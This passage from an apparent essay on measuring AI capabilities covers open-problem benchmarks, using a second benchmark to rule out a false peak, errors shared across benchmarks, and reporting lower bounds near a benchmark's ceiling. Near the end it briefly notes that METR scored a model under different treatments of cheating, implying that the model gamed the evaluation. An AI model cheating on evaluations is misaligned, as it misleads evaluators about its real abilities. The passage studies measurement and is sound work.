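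Evaluators can use unsolved research problems, which have no answer key to leak and no fixed ceiling. The mathematics project First Proof collects such problems, and FrontierMath now includes a set. A genuine solution is strong evidence of ability, but success rates on open problems are hard to interpret. A model that solves one problem out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere between 0.3% and 45%. If it solves none, the problems may have been too hard for anyone. Developers may also publicise successes without reporting how many problems they tried. Once a solution is public, later models can learn it, so a fair comparison requires giving all the models the problems at the same time.

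### A second benchmark as a check

A second benchmark can remove a false peak in a capability estimate if its curve has a different shape. On the earlier invented benchmark with a dip at level 4, a score of 55% fitted levels 3.5 and 4.5 equally well. Suppose a second benchmark has no dip, with expected scores of 45% at level 3.5 and 55% at level 4.5. The model scores 54% on it, with a standard error of 2 points. That is half a standard error below the expected score at level 4.5, and four and a half standard errors above the expected score at level 3.5. The probability that the model is above level 4 rises from 50% to more than 99%.

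The second benchmark doesn't have to be free of dips. It only needs expected scores at the two candidate levels that are several standard errors apart, so a dip somewhere else would do no harm, but a saturated benchmark would be no use. (Wiggle matching in radiocarbon dating works on the same principle.)

If scores on both benchmarks dip for the same reason, the second benchmark adds no information about the model's level. Suppose a safety filter causes the dip by blocking some questions, and it blocks as many on the second benchmark. The model would score about 55% on both, and levels 3.5 and 4.5 would still be equally likely, though evaluators might mistake the matching scores for confirmation.

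The same goes for any error that benchmarks share, such as weak agent software or training data that contained the answers to both. Suppose each score has an independent error of 3 percentage points and a shared error of 4. The standard error of one score is then √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. Averaging n benchmarks gives

SE = √(3²/n + 4²)

With two benchmarks this is 4.5 points and with ten it is 4.1. It can never fall below 4.

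*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found such a limit on benchmarks scored by language-model judges. On three of four benchmarks, two judges with 30 items each were more reliable than one judge could be with any number of items. On the fourth, one judge needed 153 items to match two judges with 30 each. An evaluator choosing a second benchmark should therefore look for one with different graders, software and sources of questions, even if it is noisier than a close copy of the first.

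### Reporting only what the test can measure

When a score is near the benchmark's ceiling, evaluators can report a lower bound on capability with little extra work. This is safer than reporting a single figure, which can look more precise than it is. Suppose the company in the first example tests a new model, which gets 190 of the 200 items right. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, this score of 95% converts to a capability level of 3.47. With 95% confidence, the model's true success rate is at least about 92%, which converts to a level of at least 3.2.

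The lower bound is above the company's threshold of 3.0, but that depends on the slope:

| Slope of the curve | Lower bound on the capability level |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 |

The bound stays above 3.0 as long as the slope is less than 2.4. If the company published that figure, critics who thought the curve was steeper could check whether their estimate would change the conclusion. Reporting results under several scoring rules helps in the same way. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, each with a different treatment of cheating, were more informative together than any one alone.

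A lower bound cannot support a rule-out claim, so readers need the whole posterior distribution. They can also use it to calculate the probability that the model is above or below a threshold of their own, and to see any second peak. It is better to also publish the probability of the observed answers at each capability level, so that readers can apply a different prior.

The company should also state the range of levels its test can measure, preferably before it sees the score. If it accepts a standard error of up to 0.25, the 200-item benchmark can measure levels from about 0.1 to 3.9. The company would then report only a lower bound for any score above 98%, much as METR did when it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The statement should also say which kinds of model and agent software the company has checked the curve on, since a method that works on one generation of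 models can fail badly on the next.
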